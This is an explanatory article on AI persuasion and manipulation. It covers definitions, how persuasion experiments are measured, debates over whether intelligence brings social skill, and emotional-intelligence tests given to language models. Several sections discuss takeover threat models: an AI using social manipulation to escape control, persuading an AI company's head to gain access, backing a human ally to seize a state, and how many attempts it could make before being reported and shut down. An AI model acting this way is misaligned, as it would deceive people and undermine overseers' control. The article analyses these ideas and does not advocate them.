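# Whether social skill and the lack of a body limit an AI's power to persuade and manipulate people

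## What the claims say and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Governments, AI companies and academics study it because the same ability that helps a charity raise money could also help a fraudster, a political campaign, or an AI system whose goals differ from those of the people meant to supervise it.

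Many people doubt that AI persuasion and manipulation are much of a danger. Some expect a very intelligent machine to be too socially inept to influence people. Others grant that it might talk well but think a machine without a body is powerless whatever it says.

### The two claims

The first claim owes a good deal to fiction. The genius in a film tends to lack charm, and the robot in a science-fiction comedy takes every idiom literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would threaten human survival, describe the type in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. The "smart one" in a screenplay, they write, may lack emotional intelligence, common sense, streetwise cunning or charisma. They also report the everyday version of the claim, that nerds are better at some things "but they don't run the world". (They accept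 the observation and reject the conclusion, because they count charisma as one more product of the brain.)

The claim doesn't depend on the stereotype. In its strongest form, the claim is that solving abstract problems and handling people are different abilities, and plenty of humans have one without the other. On this view, people learn to read each other by growing up among others, with a body that gets tired, hungry and embarrassed. A machine lacks that experience, so it would misjudge pride, fear and sarcasm, and people would notice and stop trusting it. It could be better at mathematics than any living mathematician and still fail to persuade a stranger to lend it ten pounds. A World Economic Forum article (2020) goes further, arguing that an AI needs a body to have a sense of self, and needs a sense of self to understand anyone else.

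The second claim is that an AI that exists only as software has limited power because it depends on people for physical acts, such as turning a key, mixing chemicals or signing for a parcel. People can refuse to help, and they can switch it off. Benjamin Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for the safety of robots, state the premise that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands".

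The best-known illustration comes from a talk the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He argued that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a carrier. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the example in June of that year.

### Three limits

The example of Hawking's cat combines limits of skill, communication channel and means of action. Hawking may not have understood cats well enough to know what would tempt one. Cats don't follow speech, so no argument could have persuaded it. And because of his near-total paralysis, Hawking could not pick the cat up.

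- **Skill** is the ability to read people, predict how they will react, and use that to get the response one wants. Another name for it is social competence.
- **Channel** is the route by which influence travels: text, voice, video, or presence in the same room. It includes the plain question of whether the target (the person whom a human or an AI tries to influence) is listening at all.
- **Means of action** are whatever turns influence into an event in the world, such as hands, money, access to other software, or a person who agrees to do the job.

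A body could affect an AI's skill, its channels for reaching people, or its means of acting. The World Economic Forum article treats a body as a source of skill. The embodiment hypothesis makes a broader claim, which Freethink's *Does AI need a "body" to become truly intelligent?* explains as the view that human-level intelligence can only emerge in something that senses and moves through a physical environment. A body also provides a channel, because people can meet it, and means, because it can lift things. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Stephan Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) draws similar distinctions within persuasion, separating what an artificial agent knows from what it says and how it delivers the message. The paper lists limited senses and limited motor control among the agent's disadvantages compared with humans. Limited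 senses restrict skill, since an agent can't respond to a frown it can't see, while limited motor control restricts both delivery and what the agent can do after the conversation.

Refuting one claim therefore doesn't refute the other. An experiment showing that a chatbot changes people's minds in writing would count against the idea that machines are socially inept, but it wouldn't show that anyone would run an errand for the chatbot. A humanoid robot that stacks boxes refutes the idea that AI has no hands, but it may lack the social skill to ask for help. These abilities are separate in people too. A gifted con artist whose calls nobody answers has the skill but lacks the channel. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, gives the example of an imprisoned crime boss, who has skill and a channel but can do nothing outside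 the prison with his own hands.

The claims overlap in one respect, because social skill can be a source of power. The crime boss runs his business through other people, so his skill gives him means he would otherwise lack. If an AI can do the same, evidence about its skill is also relevant to its power, but only as far as the people it persuades are willing and able to act.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

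Someone selling a used car can illustrate all four terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, honestly or not | The seller shows the buyer a complete service record, and the buyer decides the price is fair |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning | The seller sees that the buyer is tired and hates haggling, and drags out the talk until she signs to end it |
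| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | The seller says the car has never been in an accident, and it has |
| Coercion | Getting compliance by forcibly narrowing someone's options | The seller, who is also the buyer's landlord, threatens to evict her unless she buys |

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion and deception as one kind of manipulation. They treat coercion as separate from persuasion. They call the honest kind of persuasion "rational persuasion", in which the persuader is open about their goals and the target changes her mind only if she finds the evidence convincing after examining it herself.

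Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into three families.

The first family holds that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason. In an influential version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum equate manipulation with hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The second family treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or excessive guilt. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, describes this account as the most influential and then argues against it. The third family treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion.

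Most people would call a teenager manipulative for nagging a parent every evening for a new phone. Only the pressure account explains this case easily. The nagging isn't hidden, since the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why. It also doesn't obviously involve a trick, because the parent need not end up believing anything false or feeling anything out of place. But the pressure account has trouble with Iago, who ruins Othello by planting suspicions and hardly needs to press him.

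The looser idea that manipulation bypasses reason is both too narrow and too broad, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out. It excludes a politician who quotes scripture he doesn't care about so that religious voters will infer he is one of them, because the trick depends on their reasoning. It also includes a graphic photograph of a smoker's lung, which works on feeling and may give the viewer no new information, though few people would call it manipulative.

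Some philosophers respond by combining the accounts, so that influence counts as manipulation if it fits any one of them. Robert Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both involve mistakes. Trickery gives the target a faulty state of mind, and pressure works when she gives in against her own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen denies that any list of conditions can define manipulation, and thinks an act can only be judged by how closely it resembles clear cases. The word's meaning also varies between professions. In law, according to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), manipulation may mean inducing someone to do something they did not originally intend, which taken literally would include much honest advice.

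This matters for AI because different documents use different accounts of manipulation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, which is close to the hidden-influence view. Akbulut and colleagues emphasise circumventing or weakening the target's capacity to reason. If a chatbot openly tries to make a user feel guilty until he donates to charity, he can see what it is doing, so the first definition probably excludes the case and the second probably includes it. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act adds another test, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

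### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers mostly measure persuasion in general, because they can observe whether someone's view moved far more easily than whether it moved for good reasons. The design used by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, is typical:

1. A participant rates her agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. (The score is the average of three questions.)
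2. Software assigns her at random to a persuader, human or AI, or to a control group.
3. She exchanges written messages with her partner, typically for about 14 minutes. Nobody tells her whether the partner is a person or a machine.
4. She rates her agreement again.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. If participants could choose their partner, those who picked the AI might already be inclined to trust it, and a difference between the groups could reflect that trust rather than the AI's persuasiveness.

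People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, for reasons unrelated to any argument, such as rereading the question or guessing what the researchers hope for. To account for this, the study had control participants chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject, so they went through the same procedure without the persuasion. The amount their ratings changed is not counted as persuasion.

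Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Six people rate the statement "City buses should be free".

| Invented group | Before | After | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the persuader | 40, 50, 60 | 52, 58, 70 | from 50 to 60: +10 |
| Talked about something else | 45, 50, 55 | 48, 51, 57 | from 50 to 52: +2 |

The persuasive effect is the AI group's 10-point rise minus the control group's 2-point rise, or 8 percentage points. Without the control group, the effect would have appeared to be 10 points. If a third group had talked with a human persuader and risen by 7 points, the human's effect would be 5 points and the AI's advantage would be 3.

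The groups never start out exactly equal, so Hackenburg and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts the second rating from the first rating, the issue, the group and the number of conversations the participant has already had. The model also adjusts for each individual persuader and participant, since one gifted debater or one stubborn participant may appear in many conversations. The effect is the difference between groups that remains after these adjustments. With only six people, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 8 points. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each type of human persuader. They report each effect with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95 of 100 such studies would capture the true value.

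An effect of 8 points on an agreement scale is an average, so it does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 80. When the outcome is a yes or no, such as signing a petition, 8 points means eight more signatures per hundred people. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, so one point means an average of one extra penny per person.

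The meaning of a measured effect also depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues had their control participants read one-sided information cards on the same topic, so their study measures how much more persuasive a conversation with the AI is than reading the cards. When the control group makes small talk instead, the study compares the conversation with no persuasive material, and one would expect a larger effect.

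Neither number measures how the persuader got its result. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separately count how often the AI uses manipulative tactics, which they call propensity. They call the change in participants "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because honest and manipulative messages may both have contributed.

Participants in these studies are paid to talk, so the persuader already has a listener. The experiments are good tests of skill, but they give little idea of how many people would stay for a 14-minute political conversation if they weren't paid.

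### Attitude, behaviour and lasting change

A person can be persuaded to support free buses without doing anything to help bring them about, so researchers who want to measure behaviour have to give participants a real action to take. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real British petitions. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the campaign, and press the button. The researchers counted only those who finished. In one of the two experiments, they also offered participants a dull task, clicking on the screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation behind the petition.

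A conversation can change someone's attitude without changing their behaviour, or the reverse. A man who has favoured nuclear disarmament for thirty years might rate it 95 both before and after the conversation, yet sign a petition because nobody had asked him to before. His neighbour might move from 30 to 50 and not sign. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures, so a result about one outcome is weak evidence about the other. The researchers also acknowledge that the acts took little effort. Signing a petition takes a minute, and an AI that needed someone to break a rule at work would be asking for much more.

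Whether a change lasts has to be measured separately, by going back to the same people. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited all their participants to a follow-up survey. Those who had discussed policies rated them again five to ten months after the conversation, by which time most of the original effect had gone. Those from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the experiment and decided again how much of it to give away.

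## Arguments about whether intelligence brings social skill and influence

Long before anyone ran these experiments, people argued about whether a very intelligent machine could influence people. Yudkowsky (2008) made the best-known case that it could in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter he had drafted by August 2006. No language model could yet hold a conversation, so he argued from human and animal minds.

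### The case that social skill is part of intelligence

The argument has four steps:

1. Social skill is a product of the brain, just as mathematical skill is.
2. The intelligence that matters is whatever separates humans from other animals, and it includes social skill.
3. On a scale that covers all animals, people differ from one another very little.
4. An AI far above humans on that scale would therefore be far better than any human at persuading people, as well as at mathematics.

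Yudkowsky uses the comparison with animals to answer a familiar observation, that a professor with an IQ of 160 may have far less money and power than a chief executive with an IQ of 120. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. Yudkowsky accepts the finding but says that *g* captures only "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". The executive may score lower than the professor, but both are far more intelligent than a chimpanzee. He argues that people who hear "intelligence" and think of *g* picture a machine that plays superb chess but can't predict how anyone will react to it. Thinking of the nineteenth-century statesman Otto von Bismarck instead of Einstein wouldn't help much, because both men fit into the same small dot on the range from amoeba to human.

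On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with mice. Their concept of intelligence includes an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears and a soldier's ability to aim a rifle.

Social skill almost certainly comes from the brain. Some of what people call charisma comes from other things, such as a deep voice, a handsome face or a police uniform, but these have more effect on how a message comes across than on what the speaker chooses to say.

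The step from humans to machines is much weaker, because human brains combine mathematical and social ability but other kinds of minds might not. Earlier in the same chapter, Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He also explains that people understand one another by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because people are so alike. He makes these points to stop readers from guessing what an AI would do by imagining themselves as the AI, but they also count against his own conclusion. A mind very unlike ours couldn't use itself as a model of us, so it would have to learn about people some other way.

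Kaj Sotala suggested one way an AI could gain social skill in *Why care about artificial intelligence?*, an early essay that he says no longer fully reflects his views. He argued that everything a brain does can be expressed as mathematics, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could study the brain of a socially gifted person, learn how the talent works and copy it. If he is right, machines could eventually acquire any human talent. But the method requires an AI that is already better at neuroscience than any neuroscientist, so it gives little idea of what a less capable AI could do.

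### Separate and uneven abilities

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats social skill as one ability among several. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, he expects AIs to have very different skill profiles. He lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control or win support.

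On this account, an AI could be brilliant at research and hopeless with people. It might then use its research skills to build the social skills it lacks, so poor social skill in today's systems would be only weak evidence that next year's will have the same limit. However, social skill is hard to develop alone. An AI can check a proof by itself, but to find out whether an apology works, it needs someone to apologise to or a very good simulation of a person.

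Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that all minds fit on one scale from less to more intelligent. Yudkowsky's argument depends on that idea. Any overall score requires someone to decide how much each ability counts, and equally reasonable weightings produce different rankings. Responding to emotional cues, grasping with five fingers and understanding speech all take intelligence, they write, but nothing guarantees that a mind with one of these abilities has the others. Language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests. A good score may go with wider abilities in people, but nobody can assume that it does in a machine.

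The two philosophers expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than humans at others, sometimes within a single domain. A chatbot might therefore miss an obvious joke but still talk a man out of a belief he has held for years, so missing the joke wouldn't show that it can't persuade him.

The stereotype of the socially inept genius describes a human pattern. If machines don't follow human patterns, a machine's excellence at mathematics is no more reason to expect it to be socially clumsy than charming. Defenders of Yudkowsky can reply that a superintelligence would, by definition, exceed people in nearly every domain, including social skill. That is correct, but it doesn't establish whether a particular system is a superintelligence.

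### What the word "intelligence" settles

Part of the dispute is about definitions. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent.

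In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect an AI's main advantage over people to be the ability to process large amounts of information quickly.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Who relies on it | Does social skill follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever separates human brains from those of other animals | Yudkowsky | Yes, by definition |
| The ability to achieve goals in many domains | The definition Patel gave and then criticised | Mostly, since so many goals involve other people |
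| Skill at abstract and technical work | The ordinary meaning, as Patel sees it | Not by definition, so someone has to test it |
| Fast processing of large amounts of information | Barak and Edelman | Only as far as more information helps in dealing with people |

Once the parties agree on what "intelligence" means, researchers can test their predictions. They can check whether models become more persuasive as they improve at mathematics and code and, if so, at what point persuasiveness stops increasing.

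### The dog and the bone

Barak and Edelman think that extra intelligence soon stops adding to social influence. They are sceptical of Bostrom's inclusion of social manipulation among the powers of a superintelligent AI, because anyone who has tried to talk a dog into giving up a bone, or a child into giving up a toy, has seen how little a large advantage in intelligence can achieve.

Like Hawking's cat, a dog can't follow an argument. An adult can understand a reason, an offer or a threat, which gives a persuader much more to work with. Dogs do learn to drop things on command, but this takes weeks of practice and treats, which suggests that patience matters more here than cleverness. A child who won't give up a toy is a better example, though a parent can often get the toy by offering a biscuit.

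These objections don't refute the idea behind the example. A woman who needs her savings for the rent has a good reason to keep them, no matter how well a stranger understands her. There must be some limit to what talking can do, but people disagree about whether the best human persuaders are already close to it.

Barak and Edelman support their view with a broader argument about prediction. A powerful computer forecasts tomorrow's weather far better than a rule of thumb does, but its advantage shrinks in longer forecasts because small uncertainties grow. They expect a similar loss of advantage in long-term plans that involve many people. As evidence, they cite the average scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mean (about the 80th percentile). Doctors scored 1.2 above it (about the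 88th percentile) but earned a third as much as the chief executives. Mayors scored only 0.6 above. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

These figures show that cognitive test scores don't determine who becomes a leader. They are much weaker evidence about whether intelligence helps a leader, since all three groups scored above average, and people with the highest scores may prefer medicine to management. Yudkowsky would add that the whole table falls within the small dot that represents human intelligence on his scale. But if we can't learn anything about far more intelligent minds from differences among humans, nobody, including Yudkowsky, can be confident that greater intelligence would bring much greater influence.

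Barak and Edelman's argument applies better to building a political movement over ten years than to persuading someone in a single conversation. A conversation is a short task with a measurable result, the kind of task at which they expect AI to do best. They also list marketing among the fields in which AI will overtake people.

### Authority and trust

A persuasive AI could still lack power. Patel argues that power depends mostly on having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. He says Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate.

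*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, uses the term "keyholder" power for influence that comes from holding the right credentials. A bank moves a rich man's money because he has the right password and identity documents, however dull he is. Voters may even prefer a leader who isn't a brilliant schemer, because they can more easily check that he will serve their interests. The writer agrees with Yudkowsky that much of charm is a kind of intelligence, but compares intelligence to "privilege escalation", the hacker's term for gaining access that nobody meant to grant. A sufficiently superior mind might gain a great deal of access this way, but the writer isn't sure that any individual has made such a drastic jump since humans began to allocate resources by privilege.

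One answer is that people give others authority and trust, and winning people's trust is a social skill. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he doubts that the way companies are making AI smarter now will produce them, because they train it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, which he thinks have little to do with gaining power.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers two objections in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*: that intelligence is no match for a gun, and that an AI would have no way to get money. He replies that human intelligence produced both guns and money. That is true, but it took a great many people a very long time, so it doesn't show what a single intelligent AI could do on arriving in a world where others already hold the guns and the money.

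Patel draws the same distinction between individuals and groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while the country that had many people like him built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outwit the world. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that an AI can run as thousands of cooperating copies, so it is a group from the start. The reader thought it might also combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people, which normally belong to different humans, if it were trained on the right data.

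### Whether a small advantage would be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could help a human ally take over a state with only a slight advantage over people in persuasion, rather than the enormous one that both sides so far have mostly imagined. Its evidence is that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over states with human abilities. The AI could back many allies at once, drop those who got nowhere and wait for a crisis, as Lenin did for years. It might also need to persuade very few people, since persuading the head of an AI company could give it access to that company's models and to everyone who uses them.

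The essay begins with a friend's objection that power is something like an efficient market, in that people notice when someone is gaining too much of it and push back. People also adapt, while software has the same weakness every time an attacker tries it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a human persuader has a 5% chance of getting a stranger to agree to a risky favour, and an AI has a 6% chance. With one stranger, the difference hardly matters. If each approaches 100 strangers, and nobody warns anybody else, the human has a 99.4% chance of at least one success and the AI has a 99.8% chance. Nearly all of the effect comes from the number of attempts, so an AI that can hold a million conversations might not need to be more persuasive than people. But the calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. If the tenth stranger reports the request and someone shuts the AI down,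 the AI's chance of having succeeded by then is at most 46%.

A small advantage in persuasion may be enough when an AI can approach many people quietly and almost any of them will do. It helps much less when one particular person has to agree, or when people who refuse will alert others.

The dictators are also a selective sample. The essay's writer concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and those who succeeded had years in public life and followers who saw them as fellow citizens. An AI's human ally would also have his own interests, and once in office he would hold the authority, not the AI. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a more modest case, in which several talented people become attached to a likeable but not especially cunning AI. It gets them to work together on its behalf, more by being a useful and trusted go-between than by being eloquent.

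### What training would and wouldn't teach

Even if social skill is entirely cognitive, an AI still has to acquire it. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Knowing something about anger and apologies helps a model predict how an angry customer will answer a half-hearted apology. Novels, advice columns, sales letters and online quarrels provide plenty of material for learning this.

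A model also gets far more of it than any person does. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year (a token is a word or part of one), and that future models will train on about a trillion. That is as much as the worker would meet in 500,000 years. (Their essay gives 5 million, which doesn't match their own figures.)

But written text rarely records a pause or a glance, and it often doesn't show whether an argument worked. Training also rewards predicting text accurately rather than persuading people, so a model continuing a bad salesman's pitch should write an unpersuasive continuation.

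Developers then ask people to compare the model's answers and train it to give more of the kind those people prefer. This probably teaches the model both tact and flattery. It gives the model less practice at changing people's minds or getting them to do things they would rather not do, because raters reward the answers they like at the time.

Developers could train a model directly for persuasion by rewarding it whenever someone changes a rating or makes a donation. This is practical for short conversations, but for longer efforts, Barak and Edelman point to a problem with any training that gives a reward only at the end. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. A persuader also can't undo a bad message the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move. If each message has a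 10% chance of ruining the attempt, 35% of ten-message conversations get to the end, but only about one in 200 fifty-message conversations does.

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could simulate its target, try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that work. Another replies that persuasion often involves more than arguments. The cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games, and the same words have a different effect coming from a large, frightening man than from a small child. Practice on simulated people would therefore help only to the extent that they react as real people would, including to the fact that the speaker is a machine.

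A third commenter expected superhuman mathematics to come long before superhuman persuasion, because evolution has shaped people to persuade one another but has hardly shaped them for mathematics. The commenter had doubts about this, though, since language models already seemed fairly persuasive. In June 2026, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported evidence for those doubts in the newsletter *Import AI 462*. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in text, and the humans could match them only when the researchers artificially constrained the AI. An AI evidently does not need to have grown up among people, with a body, to persuade a stranger in a written conversation.

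## Tests of social ability in people and in AI models

On average, people with high scores on intelligence tests score slightly higher than other people on tests of social skill. If the stereotype of the socially clumsy genius were true of people, high scorers on intelligence tests would tend to have low scores on these tests.

### Intelligence and social skill in people

Psychologists can measure emotional intelligence by asking people to rate their own skill with emotions, or by giving them questions with right and wrong answers. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* (Hendel and Brysbaert, 2026) gives an example of the second kind, in which an irritating neighbour of Eve's moves to another state and test-takers choose whether Eve most likely feels regret, hope, relief, sadness or joy.

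Self-ratings are a poor substitute for these tests. Hendel and Brysbaert cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which people's ratings of their own skill had a correlation of only 0.10 with their test scores. A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.

*Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) is the broadest comparison of social ability with intelligence. It combined 87 studies with nearly 25,000 participants, and most of the studies used college students. Tests about people, like the question about Eve, had an average correlation of 0.29 with tests about things, such as numbers and shapes. Tests about things had a correlation of 0.74 with one another. Someone who is good at mathematics is therefore very likely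 to be good at spatial puzzles, but only a little more likely than average to be good at understanding people. Bryan and Mayer adjusted these correlations upwards to allow for imprecise tests.

The correlation also depends on the kind of emotional ability. A meta-analysis of about 15,000 people separates four kinds. Sally Olderbak presented it at the Association for Psychological Science session *Recent Advances in Research on the Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence* (2019).

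| Ability | Correlation with intelligence | Of 100 people in the top half for intelligence, how many are in the top half for this ability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | 0.43 | 64 |
| Managing emotions | 0.20 | 56 |
| Perceiving emotions | 0.20 | 56 |
| Using emotions to help thinking | 0.19 | 56 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. If an ability were unrelated to intelligence, the number would be 50.

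Tests of how well people read emotions from faces, voices and posture give a similar result. Across 133 groups of participants, the average correlation with intelligence is 0.19. The correlation is higher for tests that combine face, voice and body than for tests that use still pictures.

Even if more intelligent people are slightly better at reading others on average, a small group of brilliant people could still be unable to do it. Egeland (2019), in *Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa*, tested this by comparing 63 members of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, with 101 other adults. The Mensa members were better at recognising emotions overall, and especially anger. Their scores also varied no more than those of the other adults, whereas they would have varied more if some members were excellent and others very poor. However, people who join a society may be more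 sociable than equally intelligent people who don't.

These findings depend on whether the tests measure social skill. Hendel and Brysbaert gave four emotion tests to 227 adults. People who did well on one tended to do well on the others, and also on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. A good vocabulary may explain part of the correlation between emotion tests and intelligence tests if it helps people with both. Emotion test scores did not correlate with how well people said they got on socially, based on their answers to questions about friends, confidence in company and satisfaction with life. However, people are poor judges of their own social lives. They may overestimate their social skill, or feel lonely despite being socially skilled.

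### How selection creates a false trade-off

Many people are nevertheless sure from experience that brilliant people tend to have worse social skills. This may be true of the people they know, if they met them in a place that selects its members.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, half have high intelligence, half have high social skill, and the two traits are unrelated. A school admits everyone who is high in at least one.

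| | High social skill | Low social skill |
|---|---|---|
| **High intelligence** | 25 admitted | 25 admitted |
| **Low intelligence** | 25 admitted | 25 rejected |

Only half of the highly intelligent pupils among the 75 are socially skilled, while all of the others are. A pupil judging from these classmates would think that intelligence reduces social skill. The correlation between the two was 0 among the applicants but is −0.5 among the pupils, because the school turned away everyone who had neither quality.

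The same thing happens if intelligence and social skill are slightly correlated, as the real tests suggest. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people have both, 30 have neither, 20 have only high intelligence and 20 have only social skill, which gives a correlation of 0.2. The school now admits the 70 people who have at least one. Of its highly intelligent pupils, 60% are socially skilled, compared with all of the other pupils, as before.

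Employers can create this pattern without meaning to, through an effect statisticians call Berkson's paradox. A software company might hire a rude programmer who writes superb code and a mediocre one whom clients love, but it has no reason to hire a rude programmer who writes bad code.

### Leaders with very high IQs

Intelligence might also help people socially up to a point and then hinder them. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 379 middle managers, most of them in multinational companies. About eight colleagues rated each manager's leadership, and 171 of the managers took an intelligence test. Ratings of good leadership rose with IQ up to about 120, then levelled off, and had started to fall by an IQ of about 128.

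Simonton predicted a peak like this in 1985. He assumed that people can't properly follow a leader whose IQ is more than about 16 points above their own, and that anyone with a higher IQ than the leader may challenge him. The best IQ for a leader then maximizes the gap between the share of people who can follow him and the share who might challenge him. The calculation below assumes a group with an average IQ of 100.

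| Leader's IQ | People up to 16 points below the leader | People above the leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 points |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | 11 points |

The gap is largest at an IQ of 119. Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the managers' staff had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected a peak at about 124, close to the one they found.

The evidence that very high intelligence hurts managers is thin, because few of those studied scored that high. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 10 to 15 of the 171 were above 128. The ratings also measured how colleagues saw the managers rather than what the managers achieved. Selection may also explain part of the result, since a company might promote a brilliant engineer despite his poor manner. Antonakis and colleagues point out that none of the companies reported selecting people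 by intelligence score, but a company can favour clever people without testing them.

Simonton's prediction also assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say, because doing so would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if simpler messages worked for everyone, more intelligence would always help. A manager has to address everyone in the same meeting, but a chatbot can explain an idea to a ten-year-old and to a professor in separate conversations, without either hearing the other's version. An AI therefore need not share this handicap, even if very clever managers do have it.

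### Emotional-intelligence tests taken by AI

Psychologists have given language models the same tests that they give people. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, used five of them. They tested six models in December 2024 and January 2025: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Copilot 365, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1. Each model took every test ten times. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people. Here are the scores on three of the tests:

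| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best action for someone in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| Choose the emotion that a situation would cause | 78% | 60% |
| Read a longer story and name the two emotions the character feels | 85% | 67% |

The other two tests concern emotions at work, and the models beat people on both. They scored 86% on managing one's own feelings and 75% on dealing with somebody else's. In one question, a colleague has just lost his job and bursts into tears while telling you, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening until he calms down, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and suggesting that you start discussing how to transfer his projects.

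The comparison with people has limits. The human scores came from earlier studies, mostly of students and paid online participants, rather than from people tested alongside the models. The right answers came from experts or psychological theories, so a high score shows agreement with expert opinion. The tests did not measure whether the chosen responses would help a real person, such as a crying colleague.

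The models might also have seen the questions during training, since all the questions for three of the tests are available online. However, the models had their highest average score on the test of managing one's own feelings, whose questions Schlegel and colleagues could not print because they are under copyright. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. The 467 people who took both versions found them equally difficult on average. Other participants judged that 88% of the new situations were not very similar to any of the originals. ChatGPT-4 could therefore invent an upsetting situation and a set of better and worse responses to it, rather than only repeat answers to familiar questions. The researchers helped by telling it the right answers to the questions it had got wrong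 and refining their instructions until the new questions had the right form.

Earlier studies had similar results. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) found that models can judge social situations better than people. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-3.5 outscored the average person at describing how fictional characters would feel.

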